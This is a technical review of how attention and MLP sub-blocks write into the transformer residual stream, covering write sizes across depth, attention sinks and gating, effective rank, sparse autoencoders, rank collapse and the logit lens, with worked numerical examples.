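Under pre-normalization, the length of a sub-block's input does not depend on how long the stream has become. At the start of training, as Csordás and colleagues explain, all sub-blocks therefore produce writes of the same expected length, and the stream accumulates them. If every write has length $w$ and is perpendicular to the stream, the squared lengths add up. After $n$ writes the stream has squared length

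$$\lVert h_1 \rVert^2 + n w^2.$$

Suppose the embedding and every write have length 1, and each write is perpendicular to the current stream. The stream then has length 2 after three writes and length 10 after 99. Although the writes are equally long, the first turns the stream by 45 degrees, the fourth by 27 and the hundredth by less than 6.

For a given size, the more closely a write aligns with the stream's direction, the more it lengthens the stream. A write shortens the stream only if $c$, the cosine between the two, is below $-r/2$, where $r$ is the write's norm divided by the stream's. With $r = 0.2$, the threshold is −0.1, so a write with a cosine of −0.05 still lengthens the stream.

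Training could offset this growth by giving later layers larger weights, which would make their writes longer. But most training runs use weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero and makes this harder.

As the stream grows, early writes also make up a smaller share of what later layers read. A write of length 1 is much of the normalized input when the stream has length 2, but only a small part when the stream has length 10. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) report in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that the Kimi team calls this dilution. For this reason, the team's Kimi K3 model replaces the plain sum with one that uses the learned weights of Attention Residuals.

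### The drop in the middle of the network

Csordás and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of relative write size. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ran it on ten random grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each layer, they averaged the relative size of the attention write, the MLP write and the two combined.

The stream grew rapidly with depth, and the writes grew more slowly. The size of the writes relative to the stream stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The simple model of equal perpendicular writes would predict a smooth decline instead.

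Llama 3.1 8B and 405B showed the same pattern. The Qwen 3 models fit it less well. In the 8B and especially the 14B model, the relative size of later writes was more stable than in Llama. Qwen 3 32B was an exception, because its early layers contributed less than its late ones. The mid-network drop is therefore well supported for Llama 3.1, at least on math problems, but it does not occur in all pre-normalization models.

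The direction of the writes changed at about the same depth. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine between the writes and the stream was near 0 in the first layer, then mostly positive for a stretch, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle, it switched abruptly to positive. The other Llama and Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

Csordás and colleagues interpret a cosine of 0 as adding a new feature to the stream, a negative cosine as erasing existing features and a positive one as strengthening them. On this reading, much of the first half of the network removes information from the stream, and the second half amplifies what is already there. They state two limits to the interpretation:

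- Models probably store many more features than the stream has dimensions, using directions that overlap. This is known as superposition. Strengthening one feature then also changes the measured amount of others, so the link between cosines and features may not carry over to real models.
- A write can erase or strengthen old features and add new ones at the same time, and the cosine does not register the new ones.

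A two-dimensional example shows the second limit. Let the stream be (10, 0) and the write (−0.5, 2). The write removes only a twentieth of the old component, and 94% of its squared length lies in a new direction, although its cosine with the stream, −0.24, might suggest erasure. A layer can therefore have a slightly negative average cosine and still mostly add new information.

### What happens when a layer is skipped

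A short write can still matter a great deal to later layers, and a long one can go unused. Csordás and colleagues therefore also tested what depends on each layer. They ran a prompt normally and then ran it again with layer $s$ skipped, so that the stream passed it unchanged. For every later layer $l$, they computed how much its own contribution had changed:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert},$$

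where the bars mark the run with the skipped layer. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts instead of the average, because a late layer might matter only in the rare cases that need a long computation.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what many later layers wrote. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but it changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer did. The late layers seem to make important adjustments to the prediction largely independently of one another.

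In a second version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens, which the change can reach only through attention. Apart from a few at the very top, layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, so attention at those tokens makes little use of what these layers write at earlier ones. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B showed the same contrast between the two halves.

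Qwen 3 8B and 14B also behaved this way, though less clearly. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers did not seem to build on what other early layers had computed at previous tokens. The model began to integrate information across tokens only around layer 40, and one layer appeared to move most of the information forward at once.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mainly refines the prediction for the current token. They found further support by applying the model's output layer directly to the stream at each depth. The predictions began to approach the final one at about the depth where the writes shrink. The skipping tests remove attention and MLP together, so they cannot show how much of the effect comes from attention. Other experiments test this by removing only the attention sub-blocks.

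### Do harder problems change the writes?

Ten grade-school math problems might not reveal whether models use late layers more for difficult problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score did not rise with difficulty across five levels of competition math or across questions that require different numbers of reasoning steps, with 20 examples for each level or number of steps.

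Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with tighter control in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*. They used short family stories in which the model has to combine two to ten relationships. In one story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the text ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The answer is always a single token, so the model has to finish the reasoning within one pass through its layers.

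Curth and colleagues measured each layer's combined update, not the attention write alone. In most of the pretrained models they tested, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, updates were smaller relative to the stream in later layers. The updates were nearly perpendicular to the stream in the middle layers and pointed increasingly along it afterwards. Phi-1 was the main exception, as the cosine between its updates and the stream showed the reverse trend. These results extend the main finding of Csordás and colleagues to more models and another task.

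The effect of difficulty depended on training. Curth and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. In nearly all of these models, updates had a markedly lower cosine with the stream when the story contained more relationships, which the researchers take as a sign of more new computation on harder problems. Results were mixed for the pretrained models, but where there was a difference, cosines were usually closer to zero on easier stories. Among the pretrained models, only GPT-2 and Pythia sometimes resembled the finetuned ones.

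Other measurements in the same study suggest that some pretrained models do adapt. In several larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer became readable from the stream several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Activation patching showed that information about a relationship usually began to spread to other tokens at earlier layers when the story was longer.

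The clearest adaptation appeared in models that had lost their general abilities. Finetuning all the weights of GPT-2 Large raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 15.6 to more than 1,000. Training only small additions to the attention weights left perplexity at 15.7 but produced weaker signs of adaptation. Csordás and colleagues similarly found that small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps of a calculation, while a finetuned Llama model mostly did not. Transformers can evidently learn to adjust their depth to the problem, but general pretraining seems to favor this only weakly. The angle between the update and the stream is not a dependable sign of this adjustment.

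### Heads that write almost nothing

The heads in a layer contribute very unequally to its attention write. Liu and colleagues ran OPT models once to see which heads produced large outputs for a given token, and then again with only those heads. They could silence about 80% of the heads with little change in the predictions. Different inputs needed different heads, so most of the silenced heads were useful for other inputs. When a trained predictor chose the heads in advance, OPT-175B kept its accuracy with about half of its heads.

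A head cannot easily stay silent, because its attention weights have to sum to 1. As Elhage and colleagues noticed, it can instead attend to a default token with a small value vector. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It is usually the first token of the text, often a special marker for the beginning. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, gives a simple bound that holds for any softmax head:

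$$\Big\lVert \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j \Big\rVert \;\le\; \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \lVert v_j \rVert.$$

If ordinary tokens have values of length 1 and the first token has a value of length 0.05, a head that puts 90% of its attention on the first token produces a result of length at most 0.145.

In the ideal case the first token's value is exactly zero, and the result is

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j = (1 - A_{i1}) \sum_{2 \le j \le i} \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{i1}}\, v_j.$$

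The sum on the right is what the head would produce if the first token did not exist. Attention to the sink scales this sum by $1 - A_{i1}$. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that a head with all its attention on the sink writes nothing only if the sink's value is zero.

Measurements in trained models match this account. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's stream vector becomes far longer than those of other tokens after the first few sub-blocks, while its keys and values are much shorter than theirs. Normalization removes the extra length before the head reads the stream, so the small values must come from the stream's direction. The first token still attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries of other tokens. Some heads have a sink even in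 the first layer. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports one such head in Llama 3.1 8B, where the first token's value is already close to zero.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that uses the first token as a default sink. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. In the paper's example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector of any token and the first token had the shortest. The head therefore makes a large write when the previous token is an apostrophe and a very small one otherwise.

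Sinks are common. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average, and found sinks in 77% of heads in GPT-2 XL, 92% in Llama 2 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B. Barbero and colleagues used a threshold of 80% and found sinks in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Sinks were weakest in the middle layers. More idle heads in the later layers could help explain why attention writes shrink there, but this is untested because Csordás and colleagues measured whole sub-blocks, not single heads.

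An experiment by Gu and colleagues supports the volume-control account. They trained small models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters and gave each head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The sinks moved from the first token to the extra key, and the models predicted text just as well. When they instead fixed the extra value at a large nonzero vector, most of the attention on the extra key disappeared and sinks returned to the first token. The heads evidently needed a key that could receive attention without adding anything to the residual stream.

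Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect the model from mixing tokens too much. Repeated averaging over many layers tends to make the vectors of different tokens alike, and idle heads slow this down. They trained models with about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens but many at longer lengths. They also replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, and the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when the beginning marker was missing. The Gemma test is harder to interpret because removing the marker also gives the model unfamiliar input. In one of their own small models, which always had the marker in training, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

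*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may depend on the first token without needing every head that attends to it. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of identifying inactive heads in 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They set the outputs of the heads each method identified to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On average, they could zero out more than 12% of heads for a given input and keep accuracy within 1% of the original.

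The best indicator of an inactive head was the average length of its output relative to the outputs of other heads in its layer. This measure ranked first in eight models and in the top three in 13. Attention to the first token was less reliable and missed more than 7% of the inactive heads on average. A head can also produce a small output by spreading its attention over several tokens with small values, so we can't tell how much a head writes from its attention pattern alone.

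The 12% figure is much lower than the 80% that Liu and colleagues reported for OPT, but the studies used different models and tasks. Liu and colleagues also chose heads separately for each token, whereas Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose them once for a whole input and never silenced more than about 30%.

### Gates instead of sinks

If sinks exist because a head has no other way to write almost nothing to the stream, a model that can shrink a head's output more directly should not need them. The gated attention of Qiu and colleagues has gates that can shrink this output toward zero. In their 15-billion-parameter model, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer it fell from 83% to 4%. The average gate value was only 0.116, so most of the gates were nearly closed most of the time.

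Qiu and colleagues also tried weaker gates. The table shows how much attention the first token received and the size of the largest entries in the stream, averaged over layers.

| Type of gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Largest stream entry | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Separate gate for each entry of each head's result | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
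| One gate per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Same gates for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| Gate on the values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Gates that ignore the input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Gates that cannot go below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

Sinks nearly vanished only when each head had its own gate that depended on the current token and could close completely. A gate on the values does not meet these conditions because it depends on the attended token rather than the current one. Gates that could not go below 0.5 improved perplexity but left the sinks almost intact.

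The gate on the values removed most of the extreme entries in the stream but left much of the attention on the first token, so attention sinks do not require these entries, although the two usually occur together. Qiu and colleagues trace the extreme entries mainly to MLP sub-blocks in early layers. Where these entries occur, they make a token's stream vector so long that every later write is small by comparison.

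Changing the softmax itself can have a similar effect. One method adds a constant $e^b$ to the denominator, so that the attention weights can sum to less than 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to a gate:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^b + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}} = A_{ij}\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}{e^b + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

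If any token has a high score, $g_i$ is close to 1 and the head writes normally. It is close to 0 when all scores are low, which shrinks the head's write without changing the tokens' relative weights. The simplest version sets $b = 0$, which adds 1 to the denominator. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that this version reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

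Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function that scores each token independently. In a model with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, while the loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 instead of 3.07. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights in smaller models to sum to 1, the sinks came back. The requirement that the weights sum to 1 is therefore at least part of the cause.

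In real models, attention to a sink still adds something to the residual stream. Every token that attends to the first token receives a multiple of the same vector, $W_O v_1$, so the outputs at many positions share a direction. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) analyses sinks in these terms and examines how a gate can suppress the shared part without shrinking the whole output by the same factor. The first token came to dominate both the attention and the representations during training without a gate, and adding one made both effects much weaker.

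The effect of gating may depend on scale. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce it in models with about a million parameters, where changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink. They caution that such small models do not predict the behaviour of large ones. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and linear attention, which has no softmax, in the other 69. Its developers have published benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks.

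## Which directions attention writes occupy

Two attention sub-blocks can add vectors of the same length, at the same angle to the residual stream, and still differ in how many directions those vectors cover. One might write along the same few directions for every token, while the other uses thousands. To measure this, researchers stack the vectors added for many tokens as the rows of a matrix and calculate how evenly the rows spread over the available dimensions.

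### Effective rank

The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every direction in which its rows vary, however slightly. For real data it is almost always the maximum. Effective rank, which Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli introduced in 2007, also takes into account how much the rows vary in each direction. A singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value $\sigma_k$, which is large if the rows extend far along that direction. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values' shares:

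$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

If four singular values are equal, the effective rank is 4, and if only one is nonzero, the effective rank is 1. For the values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 × log 2, or about 1.21, which gives an effective rank of about 3.36 out of a possible 4. All four directions are in use, so an effective rank below the maximum does not mean that any direction is unused.

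Other measures give very different numbers for the same matrix. Some researchers apply the entropy formula to the squares of the singular values, which gives more weight to strong directions. The squares here are 16, 4, 1 and 1, so the effective rank drops to 2.28. Stable rank, the sum of the squares divided by the largest square, is 22/16, or about 1.4.

### Attention writes and MLP writes compared

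Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, made the most extensive measurements of this kind. They mainly studied the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which has a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, and ran the model on SlimPajama, a large collection of English text and code. They recorded 10 million vectors for each of the attention write, the MLP write and the residual stream after the layer. Before the decomposition, they subtracted the average vector and left out the rare vectors of extreme length.

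The attention writes had an effective rank of about 2,500, or roughly 60% of the dimensions, while MLP writes and the residual stream reached about 90%. Five separate samples of 10 million attention writes gave almost identical values. The singular values also fell faster for attention writes, with only 74.7% exceeding 1% of the largest one, compared with all of them for MLP writes and the stream.

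Directions with little variation could still matter to the model's predictions, so Wang and colleagues also tested how many directions those predictions depend on. They set the vectors to zero, which raised the model's loss, and then restored the strongest directions step by step. Recovering over 99% of the lost performance took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention writes, 95.3% for MLP writes and 96.9% for the stream. Zeroing one attention write removes a single term of the sum, whereas zeroing the stream removes everything the model has computed so far. The remaining 1% is therefore probably a much smaller absolute loss for attention than for the stream, which makes attention's low figure more striking.

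The difference between attention and MLP writes also appears in other models. The table gives the effective rank at the middle layer as a share of the stream's dimensions.

| Model and text | Attention writes | MLP writes | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, SlimPajama | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M, SlimPajama | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8B, SlimPajama | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, SlimPajama | 44% | 58% | 39% |
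| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, GitHub code | 59% | 85% | 49% |

Attention writes have a lower effective rank than MLP writes in every row. They also have a lower effective rank than the stream, except in Qwen3-4B and in Qwen3-8B on code, where the stream's is lower. The description of attention as writing into a small part of a stream of almost full effective rank fits Llama and Pythia better than these Qwen models.

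*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rank for "attention outputs" in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at 0.1% to 0.5% of the maximum. This figure doesn't describe the attention write, because Ramasinghe and colleagues measured queries, keys and values, which a head computes before it combines any tokens. They also used stable rank, which a single strong direction can lower.

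### The role of the output matrix

A direction can be weak in the attention write because the heads' results vary little along it, or because the output matrix shrinks it. Wang and colleagues separated these two causes. Let $r$ be the heads' result vectors placed end to end, so that the write is $a = W_O\, r$, and let $e$ be a direction in the stream with length 1. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(e \cdot a) = \lVert u \rVert^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\hat{u} \cdot r), \qquad u = W_O^\top e, \qquad \hat{u} = \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}.$$

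The first factor comes from the output matrix and the second from the heads. In the strongest directions, the spectrum of the write closely followed that of the heads' results. The decline in the weakest directions came mainly from the output matrix.

Suppose the heads' results vary equally along two directions, with a standard deviation of 2 in each, so their effective rank is 2. If the output matrix preserves one direction and shrinks the other to a tenth, the write has standard deviations of 2 and 0.2 and an effective rank of 1.36.

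Wang and colleagues suggest that overlap between heads explains the low effective rank. As in GPT-2 small, the heads in a Llama 3.1 8B layer have just enough dimensions in total to fill the stream, so any overlap leaves some directions with little or no variation. The effective rank is also low in models whose heads do not share keys and values, so this sharing is not the cause.

They also suggest that architectures that counteract the low rank might make models more capable, but an experiment on head width gives some reason for doubt. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models with 0.6 billion parameters and tested how well they found information in long texts. With 16 heads of width 128 in each layer that attends to the full text, the average score was 31.3 out of 100. A version with eight heads and values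 of width 512 also scored 31.3, although the total width of its heads' results was twice as large. Another eight-head version, with values of width 128 but queries and keys of width 512, scored 37.8, although the total width of its heads' results was half that of the first model. Scores varied by several points between training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, the ability to select the right tokens seems to have limited these models more than the width available for what they copied.

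### Consequences for sparse autoencoders

The low effective rank of attention writes creates a problem for sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and many features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a grammatical role. When the vectors vary little across much of the space, many of the random directions that training starts from match the data poorly, and some features never become active. Wang and colleagues call a feature dead if it stays inactive over 10 million tokens.

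Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, allowing 32 features to be active at a time. About 80% of the features were dead for attention writes and 46% for the residual stream. At layer 23, the shares were 70% and 0.3%. The stream's share of dead features differs greatly between the two layers, although its effective rank is almost the same (3,611 and 3,634), so something besides effective rank must affect how many features die. They leave the causal mechanism open.

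One remedy for dead features is to project the autoencoder's starting directions onto the 768 strongest directions of the data. In an autoencoder with 32,768 features, 50 of them active at a time, this reduced dead features from about 16,000 to four and slightly improved reconstruction. Projecting onto random directions instead made training worse, so the benefit depends on finding the directions that the writes use.

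With a million features, the projection alone left many features dead. The researchers then added SparseAdam, a training algorithm that updates a feature only when it is active. The combination reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%. Both changes contributed to this improvement, but only the projection addresses the low rank of the writes.

### How much a head repeats the current token

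A head can attend to the current token, so some of what it writes may only repeat information already in the stream at that position. In *Exclusive Self Attention*, Zhai (2026) measured the cosine similarity between each head's result vector $r_i$, the weighted sum of values before the output matrix, and the current token's own value vector $v_i$. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, tested on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the average cosine was high and tended to increase with depth.

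This similarity arises because heads gave relatively large weights to the current token and because the values of different tokens in a sequence tended to point in similar directions. Attending to another token can therefore also add a component along $v_i$.

Exclusive self attention removes this component from every head's result:

$$z_i = r_i - \frac{r_i \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}\, v_i.$$

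Suppose the current token's value is (2, 0), an earlier token's value is (1, 2), and the head gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The result is (1.3, 1.4), whose cosine with the current token's value is 0.68. The projection changes this result to (0, 1.4). Dropping only the current token's contribution would leave (0.7, 1.4), whose cosine with that value is still 0.45. *Looped Diffusion Transformer* (2026) points out that the projection also removes whatever other tokens contribute along the same direction, and that it never makes a head's result longer.

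Zhai trained models with and without this change and compared their average accuracy on eight language tasks.

| Parameters | Standard attention | Exclusive self attention | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 53.22% | 53.48% | 0.26 |
| 1.3 billion | 56.16% | 57.19% | 1.03 |
| 2.7 billion | 58.06% | 59.42% | 1.36 |

Accuracy fell on at least one task at each size, and the smallest gain is too small to mean much by itself. But the modified models also had lower training and validation losses at all three sizes, and this advantage grew with sequence length.

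Zhai interprets the results to mean that standard attention spends part of its capacity on information about the current token, which the MLP sub-block can read from the stream anyway. The results are consistent with this, but the change also gives every head an easy way to write nothing, much as an attention sink would. If a head puts all its weight on the current token, then $r_i = v_i$, and the formula reduces this to zero. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the advantage remained when Zhai gave both kinds of model additional learned sinks. Deleting some other direction might also help. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) sets up a control for this, in which each head loses the component along a fixed random direction instead.

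An attention write can depend heavily on the current token's content and still have a cosine near 0 with the stream, because the output matrix turns $v_i$ into $W_{OV}\, x_i$, which can be perpendicular to $x_i$.

### How averaging makes tokens alike

Repeated averaging tends to make token representations alike, and in a deep network it could in principle erase the differences between them. Barbero and colleagues think attention sinks counteract this tendency.

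Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in *Attention is not all you need* (2021) that this happens very quickly in a network of attention layers with no residual connections and no MLPs. Let $X$ be the matrix with one row per token, and let $\mathrm{res}(X)$ be what remains after subtracting from every row the single vector that best fits them all. If all tokens are identical, $\mathrm{res}(X)$ is zero and $X$ has rank 1. For $L$ layers with one head each, the theorem gives

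$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X^{L}) \rVert \;\le\; \left(\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \lVert \mathrm{res}(X) \rVert^{3^L},$$

where $X^L$ is the network's output and $\beta$ is a bound on the size of the weights.

The exponent triples with each layer because differences between tokens enter the calculation three times, through the query and key in the attention scores and through the values that the head averages. If the expression in brackets equals 1 and the differences start at size 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. When tokens are similar, their attention patterns become nearly equal, and each token receives almost the same average.

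The bound guarantees collapse only when the weights and the initial differences between tokens are small enough, but Dong and colleagues also observed collapse outside these conditions in experiments. With several heads, the bracketed expression also includes the number of heads, but the exponents stay the same. MLPs can slow the collapse by stretching the differences between tokens, while layer normalization does not prevent it.

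With residual connections, the model adds the average to each token's vector instead of replacing the vector. For example, if two tokens have streams (1, 0) and (0, 1), and attention computes the plain average, (0.5, 0.5), for both, the streams become (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). The tokens would become identical without residual connections. Here, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.6, but the difference between them is still (1, −1).

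Dong and colleagues showed that, with residual connections, infinitely many choices of weights keep the differences between tokens from ever shrinking, however deep the network is. This does not prove that training finds such weights, but in their experiments on standard transformer architectures, residual connections were crucial in preventing these differences from collapsing.

The averaging effect is easiest to observe before training, when attention weights are almost uniform. In *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the researchers passed random vectors through 12 randomly initialized attention blocks, and the cosines between tokens of the same sequence rose towards 1. They also analysed a simplified layer without a residual connection that outputs the plain average of the vectors so far. After $L$ such layers, the expected cosine between tokens in a sequence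 of length $T$ is approximately

$$1 - \frac{1}{L^2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right).$$

For a long sequence, this is about 0.89 after three layers and 0.99 after 12.

Li and colleagues also compared the last tokens of different, unrelated sequences. In untrained 12-layer models, the average cosine was 0.0001 with attention alone, 0.25 with MLPs alone and 0.46 with both. Attention therefore strengthens the similarity between sequences that MLPs create, but doesn't create it alone. Common MLP activation functions treat positive and negative inputs differently, which gives all their outputs a shared component. Averaging preserves this component and largely cancels the independent parts. In a simplified model with 128 tokens, one MLP layer produced a cosine of 0.31 between sequences. Adding a second MLP layer raised it to 0.49, while adding an averaging layer instead raised it to 0.98.

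### How attention changes the spread of the stream

A study of trained models from November 2026 seems to show the opposite. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, examined the residual stream within single prompts, mainly multiple-choice questions. For a prompt with $T$ tokens and a stream of width $D$, let $\tilde{H}$ be the $T \times D$ matrix of stream vectors after subtracting the prompt's average vector from each. The token covariance map is

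$$C = \frac{1}{D}\, \tilde{H} \tilde{H}^\top.$$

Each entry of $C$ measures how similarly two tokens deviate from the prompt's average. Eliasof calculated the effective rank from the eigenvalues of $C$, which are proportional to the squared singular values of $\tilde{H}$.

In 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families, the effective rank of the residual stream fell to a minimum partway through the network and then rose again. To find out which sub-block was responsible, Eliasof measured it before attention, after attention and after the MLP in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the layer where the effective rank was lowest, attention raised it by 5.4% on average (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 10.6%) and the MLP lowered it by 6.6% (1.7% to 12.9%). These intervals are wide, but attention raised the effective rank and the MLP lowered it in both models on all three datasets.

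Attention thus increases the effective rank of the stream although its own writes have a low one, and averaging makes tokens alike although attention seems to make them more varied. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things:

| Study | Vectors | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Attention writes, MLP writes and streams from many texts | Effective rank from singular values, with the overall average subtracted |
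| Zhai | A head's results and the tokens' own values | Cosine |
| Dong and colleagues | Token vectors in networks of attention layers | Distance from the nearest matrix of identical tokens |
| Li and colleagues | Token vectors in untrained networks | Cosine, with no average subtracted |
| Eliasof | The stream within one prompt, before and after each sub-block | Effective rank from squared singular values, with the prompt's average subtracted |

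A write that varies along only a few directions can raise the stream's effective rank if the stream varies little along those directions. Suppose the stream's variance is 9 along one direction and 1 along another, which gives an effective rank of 1.38 by Eliasof's measure. A write that varies only along the second direction has an effective rank of 1, the lowest possible. If the write has variance 3 and is uncorrelated with the stream, adding it raises the stream's variance along the second direction to 4 and its effective rank to 1.85.

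The studies appear to conflict over averaging partly because they treat the component shared by all tokens differently. Adding the same vector to every token can raise their cosine similarities, as in the example with (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), but it doesn't change Eliasof's measure, which is calculated after subtracting the prompt's average. Training also matters because heads in a trained model attend selectively and can bring different information to different tokens, which adds variation within the prompt. In Pythia-410M, the effective rank was almost constant across layers before training, and the minimum developed only as training progressed.

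It is less clear why the MLP lowers the effective rank, since MLP writes spread over most of the dimensions across many texts. One possible reason is the extreme stream entries that Qiu and colleagues traced mainly to early MLP sub-blocks. If one token's vector becomes far longer than the others, its direction dominates the covariance and the effective rank falls. This would fit Qwen2.5-7B, where the effective rank reaches its minimum about a tenth of the way through the network. But when Eliasof gave all the centered token vectors the same length, a minimum inside the network still appeared for 91% of prompts, compared with almost 100% before, so long vectors are probably only part of the reason. Eliasof's figures for the two sub-blocks also describe a layer selected for its low effective rank. Attention and MLPs may affect the effective rank differently in later layers, where it rises again.

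## Reading attention writes as words

Researchers can apply a model's output layer to any vector as wide as the residual stream, not only to the stream's final vector. Applying it to an attention write gives a list of the words whose scores the write raises most. Unlike the write's length, angle and effective rank, this list gives an idea of its content. Such lists are also the basis for the claim that successive attention sub-blocks in GPT-2 have overlapping meanings.

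### The logit lens

Let $W_U$ be the unembedding matrix, with one row $u_w$ for each word $w$, and let $\mathrm{Norm}_f$ be the model's final normalization. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, reads a vector $x$ as

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}_f(x)\big).$$

Researchers usually apply the logit lens to the residual stream at successive depths. The final stream is $h_l$ plus everything that later sub-blocks add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens sets this later sum to zero. The lens therefore shows what the model would predict if it skipped all the remaining layers.

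Suppose the stream is (1, 7), the last sub-block adds (6, −6), and the vocabulary has two words, "Paris" with the vector (1, 0) and "Rome" with the vector (0, 1). Before the update, RMSNorm turns the stream into (0.2, 1.4), so the lens gives "Rome" a probability of 77%. After the update, the stream is (7, 1), which RMSNorm turns into (1.4, 0.2), so the lens gives "Paris" 77%. We can also apply the lens to the write alone. RMSNorm turns (6, −6) into (1, −1), so the lens ranks "Paris" first.

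Normalization removes the length of its input, so a write of (0.06, −0.06) would produce the same ranking, although it would barely change the prediction. Interpreting a list of top words therefore also requires knowing the write's relative size.

### Direct logit attribution

Splitting a logit into one share per component is usually called direct logit attribution. As before, a component with output $c$ contributes $(u_w \cdot c)/s$ to the logit of word $w$, where $s$ is the root mean square of the final stream.

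Ferrando and colleagues also describe a finer version for attention. The share that a head contributes by attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{s}\, u_w^\top W_{OV}\, x_j,$$

so a researcher can trace part of a word's score to one head and one earlier token.

A single share is hard to interpret because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore often compare the shares of two words. In the example, $s$ is 5, and the write contributes 1.2 to "Paris" and −1.2 to "Rome". The difference of 2.4 equals the change in the gap between the two logits, which went from −1.2 to 1.2.

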